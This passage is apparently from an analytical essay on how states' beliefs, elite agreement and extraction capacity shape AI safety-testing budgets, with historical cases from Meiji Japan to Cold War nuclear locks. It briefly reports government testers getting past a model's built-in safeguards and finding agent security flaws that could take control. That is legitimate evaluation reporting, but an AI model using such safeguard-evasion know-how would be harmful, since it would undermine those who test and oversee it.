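| Votes | close or party-line votes, or bills that pass one chamber and die in the other | few bills, or lopsided votes for small programs |
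| Budget requests | a wide gap between what one camp requests and what another will approve | small requests that pass with little debate |
| Appointments and dismissals | leaders dismiss officials over safety policy, or opponents block nominees | new officials continue the old policy without controversy |
| Reaction to a serious incident | each camp blames the other and repeats its position | no change, or a rapid increase if the veto players change their minds together |

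No single piece of evidence can settle whether elites agree. Obernolte may have withdrawn his $100 million amendment because opponents were ready to defeat it, or because even he was unsure the center needed the money. A party leader can also hide a split by keeping a bill from reaching a vote. In China, where leaders rarely vote in public, dismissals and conflicting rules from different ministries may be the best evidence available, but an official may be dismissed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as corruption or a factional dispute.

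The same ratings distinguish the interwar cases if military spending replaces safety investment. In 1925, British elites agreed that little was needed, although the navy protested. In 1936, British ministers broadly agreed to act, but on too small a scale, and the critics who demanded more had no veto. French elites were divided over the danger, the remedy and the main enemy. Hitler's actions in March 1939 quickly changed British policy because the ministers who had resisted further measures could now adopt them. In a government as divided as France's, though, a frightening AI test result might only give each camp something new to argue about, and safety spending might not rise until one camp won control or the camps made a deal.

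Over-response needs a separate check. Logrolling is likely if legislators drop their objections to a program after their own projects are added to the same bill, and nobody defends the total spending on its merits. To detect threat exaggeration, the analyst can reuse the test that separates belief from rhetoric, and also check whether the money goes toward the danger described in speeches.

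## Judging what the state can extract

Leaders may recognize a danger, agree on a remedy and still lack the means to carry it out. Extraction capacity is a state's ability to obtain money, people, information and cooperation from its society for its own ends. To raise an army, a state mostly needs taxes and recruits, but to test advanced AI it needs specialists who could earn far more elsewhere and a way to examine models that private companies own.

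### Why some threatened states copy their rivals

Structural realists expect threatened states to copy the methods of the most successful powers, because those that don't may not survive. But many states copy late or badly. *State building for future wars* (Taliaferro, 2006) explains this with two factors, external vulnerability and state power. External vulnerability gives a state its reason to change, and depends on the balance of power, geography and whether attack is easier than defense. State power is how far a government can take resources by compulsion or obtain them by agreement. It depends on the state's institutions, on nationalism, which can make people more willing to pay and serve, and on ideology, which affects how much people think the state should take.

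A state can respond by emulation (copying what works elsewhere), by innovation, or by carrying on as before. In Taliaferro's model, a vulnerable state with high capacity will usually copy, at least at first, because adopting a proven method is faster than inventing a new one. An equally capable state that feels safe can take the time to innovate. A vulnerable state with low capacity has good reason to copy but will struggle, and a low-capacity state under little threat will probably carry on as before.

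Taliaferro (2012), in *Neoclassical realism and resource extraction*, contrasts Qing China with Japan after the Meiji Restoration. Both countries faced Western powers with better weapons in the mid-nineteenth century. China lost both Opium Wars, and the reforms that followed did not halt its relative decline. In Japan, samurai from two domains overthrew the shogunate in 1867–68, and the new leaders spent twenty years methodically copying European armies, governments and technology.

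Japan did not begin with the stronger state. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) describes a country divided into 260 domains, each with considerable control over its own administration and soldiers. The new government took over the domains' registers in 1869 and began turning the domains into prefectures in 1871. It taxed individual landholders instead of villages, which weakened the village headmen who had often led resistance to taxes. It also cut the samurai's stipends, introduced conscription in 1873, and modeled its army on France's and its navy on Britain's. Reverence for the emperor and hostility to foreigners gave men from different domains a common cause.

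China's central government had a much older and larger bureaucracy but could raise little money through it. It collected about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and barely more in 1890. The court feared that a higher land tax would cause revolts and enrich local officials, whose salaries were so low that they lived partly on unofficial fees. When the government did raise taxes after the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, provincial administrators offset the increases with informal reductions. The rebellion had also forced the court to let local elites raise armies, which were loyal to those elites. Nationalism was little help, because the ruling Manchus kept a separate identity and many Chinese regarded them as barbarians.

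Haym and Motin doubt that extraction capacity was the underlying cause of the difference between China and Japan. In their view, China had dominated Asia for so long that its leaders and officials trusted the old methods, while Japan's long weakness made its elites eager for new ones. Empress Dowager Cixi did not call for thorough reform until 1901, after foreign armies had taken Beijing. If this is right, China collected little for decades partly because its leaders saw no need to collect more. The court tried in earnest only later, and then discovered how little it could rely on its own officials. Haym and Motin concede that leaders' beliefs and elite cohesion are almost impossible to separate in these cases, because the same history shaped both. Analysts therefore need to check whether a state tried to obtain something before concluding that it couldn't.

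### A rich country with a weak state

Zakaria distinguishes between national power (a country's total resources) and state power (the part its government can use). He blames a weak federal government for the late expansion of the United States abroad. The federal government grew in the 1880s and 1890s, mainly to deal with the domestic effects of industrialization, and presidents then used the stronger executive branch abroad. Zakaria also tests the rival idea that insecurity drives expansion, and finds that the United States usually pulled back from real threats and expanded when it was safer.

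In AI, American national power includes the leading companies, their chips and their researchers. State power is the share of these resources that the government can use for its own purposes, and for safety testing that share may be very small. Zakaria's history suggests that the missing capacity could come from elsewhere in government. An agency that built secure computers and hired engineers with security clearances for cyber defense could lend both to a testing body.

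A weak state has advantages too. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, Friedberg (2000) examines how the United States obtained money, soldiers, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. He finds that in each area the main alternatives officials considered and rejected would have demanded more of society and needed a more intrusive government. The separation of powers made such plans hard to pass. Ideology also counted against them. People who wanted lower taxes used it as a slogan, but some of the highest officials sincerely believed in limiting the state they ran.

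Friedberg argues that these limits helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by protecting its economy and technological dynamism and by making it easier to keep public support for a long contest. But he also thinks the results could have been catastrophic for the United States and its allies if the most determined opponents of state power had won, so he doesn't conclude that less government is always better.

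One objection is that nuclear weapons, rather than distrust of government, made a large state unnecessary. The political scientist Stephen Krasner observed that these weapons allowed even a weak government to have the world's most formidable military. Friedberg replies that other strategies compatible with nuclear weapons had powerful backers and would have required much more from society, and that the Soviet Union responded to the same weapons very differently. This is a good answer to the claim that technology determined American choices. Friedberg's claim that restraint helped win the Cold War is harder to establish, because the United States and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways.

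The same distrust of government may have helped the United States produce the leading AI companies, but it may also have left officials dependent on those companies and poorly equipped to check what they invent.

### Capacity that lies idle

Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025), in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*, argue that a state that can raise more resources often needs other conditions to turn them into military power. Taliaferro and others write as if the ability to raise them were enough. The paper's case is Russia between 2008 and 2022. Tax revenue had risen from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1998 to 24.5 percent in 2006, and the central government had regained control over the regions. Yet the armed forces stayed backward. The government abandoned one ten-year weapons program, its successor achieved little, and an attempt between 2003 and 2007 to replace conscripts with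 professional soldiers failed.

Borges and colleagues propose three conditions for turning capacity into balancing:

- **A shock:** a major incident involving actual or possible military force that calls existing policy into question. For Russia this was the five-day war with Georgia in August 2008. Russia won, but some officers had to use civilian phones or motorcycle couriers to send orders.
- **A reassessment by leaders:** the defense minister admitted that only 10 percent of equipment was modern. Reforms began that October, and a weapons program worth 20 trillion rubles followed for 2011–2020, with a target of 70 percent. By the end of 2019 the official figure was 67 percent.
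- **Battle-testing:** Russia tried out new equipment on a small scale in Crimea in 2014 and much more widely in Syria. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine came afterward.

The argument is plausible for 2008, but Borges and colleagues call their study a plausibility probe, which illustrates a theory with one example rather than testing it. Russia's earlier programs also show that its leaders wanted to modernize before the shock. They may have had the tax revenue but not the administrative skill, in which case the state still lacked capacity. The claim that Russia was still underbalancing until 2022 is more doubtful. Borges and colleagues adopt measures that count either more spending on relevant defenses or military action against a threat as balancing, and Russia had done both by 2014. Their claim also relies partly on President Putin's own justification for the invasion, and anyone who regards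 the invasion as conquest will not accept it as a response to a threat.

The narrower point also applies to AI. A government could have the money and legal authority to test models but use neither until an accident made officials reconsider. The equivalent of battle-testing might be a trial in which a new team tests a real model and learns what the team's methods miss. Without such a trial, a government may not know whether the capacity it has paid for works.

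### What a testing body runs short of

More money helps a testing body only if money is what limits it. Suppose a team has enough specialists to examine ten models a year and enough computing power for twenty, but companies give it access to only four before release. A larger budget might pay for more thorough tests of those four, but it will not let the team test a fifth before release.

**Specialists.** The ordinary US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies advertised research jobs at base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The American center's $10 million would pay for 33 people at a full cost of $300,000 each, or 16 at $600,000, with almost nothing left for anything else. But paying 200 specialists $1 million each would cost the government $200 million, only about 0.003 percent of federal spending.

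The obstacle is therefore mostly rules, which governments can change. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more than the ordinary scale. AISI has advertised senior technical posts at £145,000, more than half of it a special allowance on top of the civil service salary. That is still well below company pay, yet AISI has hired former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people will give up income for public work, at least for a few years, but a government that relies on them has to offer interesting problems and some influence over what happens next.

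**Access.** Anyone can download a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, as the American center did in 2025 to test DeepSeek's models. To test an unreleased model on a company's own servers, testers need permission or a legal right. They may also need more than the public will get, such as a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. Testers who have only a few days may miss abilities that a patient user would find.

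**Computing power.** Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a testing body need not match a company's data centers. But research on making models safer may require training them, and there the gap is large. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which serves researchers across the country, has 5,448 AI chips, while the American company xAI had about 200,000 in one complex in 2025. Computing credits from companies, like those promised to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, can help, but they make the government more dependent on those companies.

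**Information.** Testers cannot ask for a model they don't know exists. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and only they know how the models were trained, what went wrong in their own tests and how many people have access. The power to demand this information would help a government decide what to test, even if the government could not stop a release.

### Asking, buying and ordering

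Taliaferro distinguishes compulsion from agreement, and governments have tried both with AI companies. The British government tried agreement first. At its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had yet to give the British institute pre-release access. The commitment was voluntary and did not specify what each company had to provide or when.

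More specific agreements worked better. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American center access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers used publicly known methods and got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Their report appeared about four weeks after the model's release, and no law made the release depend on their findings.

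Companies have good reason to cooperate when testers find faults that are easy to fix. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attack combining them with another trick could take control about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is strong evidence that voluntary access can make products safer, but much weaker evidence of what a company would do if testers wanted to delay an important release by three months while a competitor went ahead.

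A government can also get companies to cooperate by making tests a condition of sale. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer on that scale can ask for documents, extended access to the model and the right to repeat tests after an update. But a contract covers only the products the government buys, and a company with large commercial sales can refuse terms it dislikes. Officials who want the newest model for military use because they fear a rival may also be reluctant to press for conditions that would delay it.

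A state can use legal compulsion to get information from companies that would rather not cooperate. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry, requiring developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The next president can revoke such an order, as President Trump did in January 2025. The European Union instead used legislation to give itself the power to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

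The usefulness of a legal power still depends on the people who exercise it. A company can answer a demand with thousands of pages that nobody in the agency has time to read, and it can do what a rule literally requires while volunteering nothing more. The most promising arrangement is probably voluntary cooperation with a legal power in reserve. Testers would keep the informal help that speeds up their work, and companies would know that the state could compel them if they refused.

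### Signs of weak capacity

Budget announcements rarely show whether a government can carry out its plans. Staffing records, year-end accounts and the methods sections of published tests can provide better evidence, but each sign has another possible explanation.

| Sign | What to measure | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled posts | share of technical posts vacant for over six months, and offers that candidates declined | leaders ordered a hiring freeze |
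| Unspent money | spending as a share of the sum appropriated | the money arrived late in the year |
| Announcements without outlays | share of promised money under contract after two years | a new government changed priorities |
| Reliance on company tests | share of results that officials could reproduce | the government chose to delegate and checks the work |

Unspent money is particularly useful for telling a lack of capacity from a lack of political will. If a legislature provides $50 million and the agency can spend only $20 million because it cannot hire, leaders were willing to act but the agency lacked capacity. If an agency spends all of a tiny budget and has good candidates it cannot afford, the problem is more likely to be the leaders' beliefs or disagreements. Departures from the American center are ambiguous because people may leave over pay or over decisions made above them.

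Government announcements can be misleading, as Britain's planned supercomputer in Edinburgh shows. The Conservative government chose the site in October 2023. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £800 million project, saying that its predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. Labour revived the plan in the June 2025 spending review. An analyst who counted the 2023 announcement as computing capacity would have been wrong for years, though the delay is little evidence of whether Britain could build the machine.

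### Dependence or delegation

Governments often let companies do part of a public job, and this isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Drug companies, for example, run the clinical trials that regulators use to judge their products, but regulators can still reject a trial's design, inspect its records and refuse approval. A government might learn more by making AI companies run tests to a public standard, then repeating a sample of them, than by trying to do all the testing with its own staff.

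The government may lose the ability to judge the work it delegates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX airliner on its behalf. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation regulators found that the agency had known too little about the flight-control software involved to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The agency had legal authority over the aircraft throughout, but it depended on Boeing to judge this software.

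An arrangement counts as delegation if officials choose what to test, can check the results themselves and can take the work back or penalize the company. If the company decides which model to share, for how long and which findings to publish, the government is dependent on it, even if the relationship is friendly. The voluntary tests of 2024 fell between the two, because officials designed and ran their own tests but could not require companies to give them access.

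To rate a government's capacity for a task, such as testing every leading model before release, the analyst lists what the task requires and rates each item. An item is *secure* if the government can get it even when a company objects or a private employer offers higher pay, *conditional* if it depends on someone else's continued goodwill, and *lacking* if the government cannot get it at all. The whole task gets the lowest rating of any item, because even excellent staff cannot test a model without access to it. The American and British governments both rate *conditional* for the voluntary tests of 2024.

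The rating must not rely on the size of the safety budget. Borges and colleagues note that some scholars have measured state capacity by military spending, a measure that is useless for explaining military spending. The rating must also reflect what a government could obtain if it used its existing powers. When the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models in 2026, it showed that the American government can coerce an AI company when its leaders want to. That makes it harder to blame the country's small testing program on a weak state, although stopping a product takes much less expertise than understanding it.

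## Combining the three factors into a prediction

To predict a state's response, an analyst has to apply the ratings of leaders' beliefs, elite agreement and state capacity in that order. Beliefs determine how much leaders want to spend on safety. Agreement among the veto players determines whether that amount gets into the budget, and capacity limits how much of the budget becomes useful work. An early failure hides any later one. For example, if leaders think the hazard is trivial, the state won't try to hire safety testers, so nobody will learn whether it could have.

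The scores of −1, 0 and +1 show only whether a belief was reasonable, so the analyst also records how large each danger seems to leaders. Leaders who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent will aim for a small budget whether or not a careful observer would have agreed with them. "High" in the table below means that leaders treat the danger as a serious reason to spend money or accept delay.

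| Leaders' beliefs | Elites | Capacity | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rival threat high, hazard low | agree | strong | haste, and cuts to safety | safety spending holds steady or grows while capability spending rises |
| both high | agree to act | strong | safety spending that lasts through at least two budgets | leaders cut it although their beliefs and agreement have not changed |
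| hazard high | divided | strong or weak | delay, with a token budget or last year's budget again | a large increase before one camp wins control or the camps make a deal |
| hazard high | agree to act | weak | promises well above actual spending | the agency spends nearly all the money within two years and gets the access it needs |
| hazard jumps from low to high after a shock | agree to act | strong | a jump in spending, which may overshoot | no jump in the next two budgets |

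A state has strong capacity if it is rated *secure* and weak capacity if it is rated *lacking*. A state rated *conditional* should behave like one with strong capacity until a company or an ally withdraws its cooperation.

Elites who agree that little safety investment is needed will cut a large program left by their predecessors, but divided elites will often fail to cut it, for the same reason they would have failed to create it.

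The words "may overshoot" make part of the last prediction impossible to refute. The jump is a firm prediction, but the analyst should predict an overshoot only if raters score the leaders' new belief as +1. Schweller likewise expects sudden shifts in power to produce more dramatic reactions than gradual ones. Borges and colleagues would doubt that even capable, worried leaders act at all without a shock. A state that built a large safety program before any serious accident would be evidence against their view.

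### Three invented states

The benchmark formula can show how much each kind of failure might cost. Imagine three countries, Arden, Belmark and Corvia, that face identical dangers. As before, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, *k* is $2 billion and *λ* is 0.3. Each dollar of safety spending also does 20 cents of harm by slowing the country relative to its rival, so *d* is 0.2. Each budget covers one year. Last year the chance of a catastrophe without safety spending was 0.1 percent, and all three countries spent the right amount:

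2 × ln(10 / (2 × 1.5)) = $2.4 billion.

This year better models have raised the chance to 1 percent, and the right amount is now

2 × ln(100 / (2 × 1.5)) = $7.0 billion.

Arden's leaders agree with one another and run a capable state, but they haven't noticed the change in the hazard and they exaggerate the rival threat. They still believe *p* is 0.1 percent, and they think *d* is 2. Their target is 2 × ln(10 / (2 × 3.3)), or $0.8 billion, so they cut safety spending by about two-thirds.

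Belmark's leaders judge both dangers correctly, but two camps block each other's plans. When legislators cannot agree on a new budget, they often extend the old one, so spending stays at $2.4 billion. Corvia's leaders also judge both dangers correctly and approve the full $7.0 billion. But Corvia has so few specialists and so little access to models that it can use only $3.0 billion.

| State | Leaders want | Budget approved | Money used | Expected loss plus cost of spending |
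|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Arden | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $67.2 billion |
| Belmark | $7.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Corvia | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Arden after an accident | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $15.7 billion |

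In the last row, a frightening accident has led Arden's leaders to believe that *p* is 10 percent, though it is still 1 percent, and they fear the rival as much as before. They spend $3 billion more than the benchmark, but this mistake costs only about $2 billion more than perfect judgment would. Their earlier neglect cost almost $54 billion more than perfect judgment. On this curve, spending too much on safety costs far less than spending too little. The comparison covers only money, though, and a panicked government might also ban useful systems.

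Division hurts Belmark because the hazard has changed. If *p* had stayed at 0.1 percent, last year's budget would still be right, and if the hazard had fallen, division would keep spending too high. A stuck budget is therefore most dangerous when technology changes quickly. The danger is greater still if the camps were already fighting before anyone created a safety program, because the budget is then stuck at zero.

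Corvia's ministers might find the unspent $4.0 billion embarrassing and spend it on contracts that achieve nothing. The total would rise to $32.8 billion, but the accounts would show that the government kept its promises. An analyst looking for weak capacity therefore has to check what the money produced as well as whether the agency spent it.

Arden's position at the bottom depends on the size of its assumed errors. The formula may also understate how much beliefs matter. Halving *p* from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the best budget by a fifth, from $7.0 billion to $5.6 billion. In Jones's model, the same change cuts the best budget almost in half, from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP.

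### Fixing the ratings in advance

The surest way to keep knowledge of the budget from influencing the ratings is to predict a budget that has not been set yet. For past decisions, someone should black out the spending figures in the documents before two other people read them and rate the case separately. The raters write down their ratings of elites and capacity and a range for the leaders' *p* and *d*. They then give a dated prediction to a third person, who compares it with the budget.

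The analyst also has to define what counts as a change. A cut or a jump might be a move of more than 20 percent after inflation, and a token budget might be less than a tenth of what the leaders' own beliefs would justify. Other thresholds would work, as long as nobody adjusts them after the prediction is made. Vague ratings make a prediction hard to disprove. If the raters can say only that leaders put *p* between 0.1 and 1 percent, with *d* at 0.2, the formula allows any budget from $2.4 billion to $7.0 billion.

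Budgets change slowly, so predicting that this year's budget will match last year's would often be right. The three factors are useful only if they produce better predictions than that. For states with divided elites, they often predict the same budget as last year, so a string of correct predictions for those states would be weak evidence that the factors are useful. Correctly predicting a cut, a jump or a large amount of unspent money would be stronger evidence.

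### Does domestic politics empty the theory?

The most basic criticism of neoclassical realism is that it explains everything by borrowing from its competitors. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) argue that a school of thought needs consistent assumptions that set it apart from other schools. Realists traditionally held that the distribution of power shapes what states do despite differences in what they want. Newer realists, in this account, have kept little more than the assumptions that states are rational and have no government above them. Almost every other school accepts both, so Legro and Moravcsik call the result "minimal realism".

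They criticize Zakaria for letting technology, ideology, institutions, parties, culture and race all affect how much a state can extract, without a general theory of when each matters, so almost any outcome could fit. They also examine *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), Schweller's earlier book on the 1930s, which argues that states choose allies mainly for compatible political goals. They think this reverses realism, because governments adjust their power to their goals instead of letting power limit their goals.

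Legro and Moravcsik's criticism of Joseph Grieco, who studied trade negotiations, matters most for safety budgets. Grieco argued that states differ in how much they mind a partner gaining more than they do. Legro and Moravcsik knew of no attempt to measure this sensitivity separately from what states did. Analysts could make the same mistake with *d* in the benchmark formula by inferring a high *d* from a small safety budget and then using it to explain that budget, which would be circular.

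*On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (Narizny, 2017) calls neoclassical realism incoherent and unnecessary and recommends that scholars abandon it. Narizny prefers liberalism, which in international relations means explaining a state's goals by the domestic groups that control it. Neoclassical realism's growing list of domestic factors is easy to criticize. In *Forum* (2020), Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues mention studies that use regime type, the media, culture, identity and ideas, among others. They are neoclassical realists and see this variety as a strength. The variety may well help a historian, but it makes prediction harder.

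In *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016), Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell sort the domestic factors into leaders' images of the world, strategic culture, relations between state and society, and domestic institutions. In their theory, leaders' beliefs should matter most in a crisis, when few other people have time to intervene, and institutions and society should matter more over longer periods. Marion Messmer, who reviewed the book, notes its long chapter on method, which recommends following a decision step by step through the historical record. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the book claims to offer theories that can predict anything from behavior in a crisis to long-term change in the international system.

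The three defended their approach in a 2018 exchange of letters by Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues. They rank leaders' goals, with the state's survival and autonomy first, its power second and everything else third. Leaders in a safe environment can pursue the lower goals. Leaders in immediate danger of losing office may temporarily sacrifice some security if they believe the damage will not be too great. Narizny asked what "immediate" means, since a British government can fall at any time and American elections come every two years. He also objected that the claim is impossible to refute because it depends on what the leader privately believes about the damage.

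Narizny is right about the rule as written, but an analyst can make it testable by defining "immediate danger" as, for example, an election within twelve months or a government without a majority, and by having raters use earlier documents to judge beliefs about the damage. The book's rule about time is already testable. The book would be wrong if leaders' beliefs explained an annual testing budget better than institutions did, but institutions explained the response to a sudden accident. Its reply is therefore more useful as a guide to building testable theories than as proof that neoclassical realism is one.

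In the same exchange, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent raise a different objection, that domestic politics explains too little to be worth including. They found that between 1816 and 1990 great powers responded promptly to other states' military buildups and innovations about 80 percent of the time, which leaves domestic factors to explain only the exceptions. But this finding is about arms. If it carries over to AI, governments should reliably match a rival's capability spending, but domestic factors could still determine how they respond on safety.

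Brian Rathbun answers the charge of borrowing by arguing that no school owns domestic politics. Realists can use it to explain mistakes, such as doing too little against a threat. This requires a way to recognize a mistake. Linde Desmaele, in the forum by Meibauer and colleagues, repeats the structural realist answer that international competition rewards some behavior and punishes the rest. But outcomes are poor evidence of whether a state handled a rare risk well. A state that ignores a 1 percent risk will escape harm 99 times in 100, and a careful state may suffer from someone else's accident. The standard for judging safety spending therefore has to come from a calculation like the benchmark, even though its inputs are doubtful.

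Reviewers have also found Schweller's variables cumbersome and hard to code. Four variables with two values each give 16 combinations. R. McKay Stangler, who reviewed Schweller's book in 2012, thought it never quite overcame the objection that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Applying three factors in order is simpler but loses some detail. For example, it doesn't separately account for a regime that fears arming its own people, though this probably matters little when the policy is to hire a few hundred engineers.

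It remains an open question whether this approach deserves the name realism. *Neoclassical realisms vis à vis other theories of foreign policy* argues that it does because it works from the top down, whereas its competitors work from the bottom up. The analyst can check whether outside pressure matters by finding a state whose domestic ratings stayed the same while its rival grew much stronger. If neither the state's capability spending nor its safety spending changed, the word "realism" adds nothing, and a purely domestic explanation would be better.

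### Rival explanations

The simplest competing explanation is that rivalry alone drives safety down, regardless of domestic conditions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Safety slows capability, so both countries reduce safety to the lowest workable level. But this payoff omits any harm from unsafe AI. A country that valued only its own capability would cut safety just as far without a rival, so the result is little evidence of how rivalry affects leaders who fear both falling behind and unsafe AI.

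The other explanations concern what happens inside a state or among its allies.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Company lobbying | officials adopt companies' wording soon after meeting them, and legislators with AI firms in their districts vote alike across parties | policy stays the same when companies change their position |
| Party ideology | spending changes when another party takes power, without new evidence about either danger | both parties support similar budgets |
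| Bureaucratic interest | agencies support safety work they would run and oppose the same work elsewhere | an agency backs a competing agency's program |
| Public opinion | spending follows the polls, especially before elections, and goes to harms that voters can see | budgets ignore a large and lasting shift in opinion |
| Free-riding on others' safety research | spending falls after an ally's rises, and officials use the ally's results | spending rises along with the ally's |
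| Sincere belief that the risk is low | private statements match public ones, and worse test results lead to more spending | leaders admit the danger in private or ignore bad results |

The effect of **lobbying** is hard to measure, even when the lobbying is well documented. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described AI as an international contest when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan. It argues that this framing makes regulation look like a threat to national survival. But officials who already believed in the race would have welcomed the same language, so we need to know whether their belief came before the lobbying. Companies also want different things from government. Anthropic's submission asked for more government testing of models, so we can't infer from the existence of lobbying alone whether it pushed the testing budget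 up or down.

Lobbying, ideology and public opinion may also affect spending through the three factors. A company might persuade a minister that the hazard is small, or persuade one veto player to block a bill. In that case the ratings would still predict the budget, and lobbying would explain the ratings. Lobbying would be a rival explanation if it predicted spending that the ratings do not predict.

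**Bureaucratic interest** can keep a program running after it no longer has a purpose. Desmaele points out that officials protect their department's powers partly to keep their jobs, even if the department began as a response to foreign pressure. This could preserve a safety office through a change of government, but it could also lead a defense ministry to resist testing by outsiders.

In the benchmark formula, **free-riding** means that each dollar an ally spends on research replaces one domestic dollar, provided the research is just as useful at home. A country that should spend $7.0 billion alone should spend $4.0 billion if its ally spends $3.0 billion. An ally's spending on testing will replace less domestic spending, because a foreign institute may lack access to the country's own models. Economists who study alliances usually expect small members to free-ride on large ones, so it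 would be unusual for the United States to free-ride on Britain.

**A sincere belief that the risk is low** is the hardest to separate from the theory, because beliefs are one of its three factors. If the belief was reasonable when leaders held it, their small budget is not a failure. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how such a belief could produce a race without lobbyists or feuding parties. In their model, two companies advance toward or beyond a safety threshold that rises steadily. When the risk is low and the companies discount the future enough, both race forever. When the risk is higher, the company behind can keep racing while the company ahead stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. Gan notes the further result that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. If governments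 reason this way, bad test results should make the leading country slow down.

A confident belief that the risk is low explains a budget of zero better than a token one. Jones ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best budget was zero in 33.1 percent of runs, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2 percent. A sceptical government might still pay for a few cheap tests, but it should then spend more if the results are alarming. A government that keeps a token budget after such results is more likely to be divided or unwilling to learn than merely sceptical.

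## Testing the prediction: safety inside American and Soviet programs

For forty years the United States and the Soviet Union ran dangerous programs against each other, and each had to decide how much to spend on protecting its people from its own programs. Missile and space budgets after Sputnik show how a state responded to its rival, while the cases below show how much effort a state put into safety during the rivalry. Officials made that effort by spending money, changing designs, accepting delays and giving up military performance.

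### Bombs that had to be ready

In the early years of nuclear weapons, American crews kept the nuclear material apart from the bomb and often inserted it on the way to the target. According to The President and the Bomb (1998), an online archive, this became impractical once bombers had to be ready to leave at a moment's notice. Bombs with the nuclear core sealed inside entered the stockpile in 1957, soon after the Strategic Air Command began keeping some of its bombers loaded and on alert. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that the two changes together drastically altered the problem of weapon safety. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had increased both the hazard and the demand for speed.

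Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. His history is candid and detailed, but he took part in the arguments it describes. In 1959 he coordinated a multimillion-dollar program to fit warheads bound for Europe with switches that sense the conditions of a real flight, such as acceleration. Some of Sandia's weapon designers resented being ordered to add them, partly because they had to explain to the military why a finished design needed a safety change.

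In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes a later memo in which the Sandia engineer Parker Jones concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to such an accident, and kits were on their way for the Air Force to install. After the crash the Air Force withdrew that type of bomb until it had made the change. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that units in the field installed such modifications on time.

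### Locks ordered by a president

In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and afterward criticized how the United States kept custody of weapons assigned to its allies. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, knew that Sandia engineers had built a switch that closed only when it received a code. Three high-level committees examined the idea in 1961, and some of their studies concluded that guards were enough. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until plans for locks were under way.

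The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Kennedy's order of 6 June and a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The memo listed four purposes a lock on a nuclear weapon might serve: stopping a psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and making a seized weapon useless. Wiesner thought the available locks could not fully achieve the last. He offered five programs, the smallest covering only Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every American weapon assigned to NATO, cost about $23 million and was due for completion in August 1964. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of competing work.

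The three factors predict this outcome. Kennedy and his advisers feared both the Soviet Union and an unauthorized explosion, the president could order the change and Congress would fund it, and Sandia had a working device. No one had yet fired a weapon without authorization, so the case counts against the view that capable states act only after a shock.

But the United States gave up very little in its contest with the Soviet Union by using the locks. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could restore the old level of readiness at any time by releasing the code to the American custodian in the field. The locks also kept an ally from starting a war, which Washington wanted to prevent for reasons largely unrelated to accidents. Officials moved more slowly where a lock might delay a retaliatory strike. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off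 a decision on the main American land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. As late as 1990, a submarine crew could physically launch its missiles without a code from outside.

### One chance in a million

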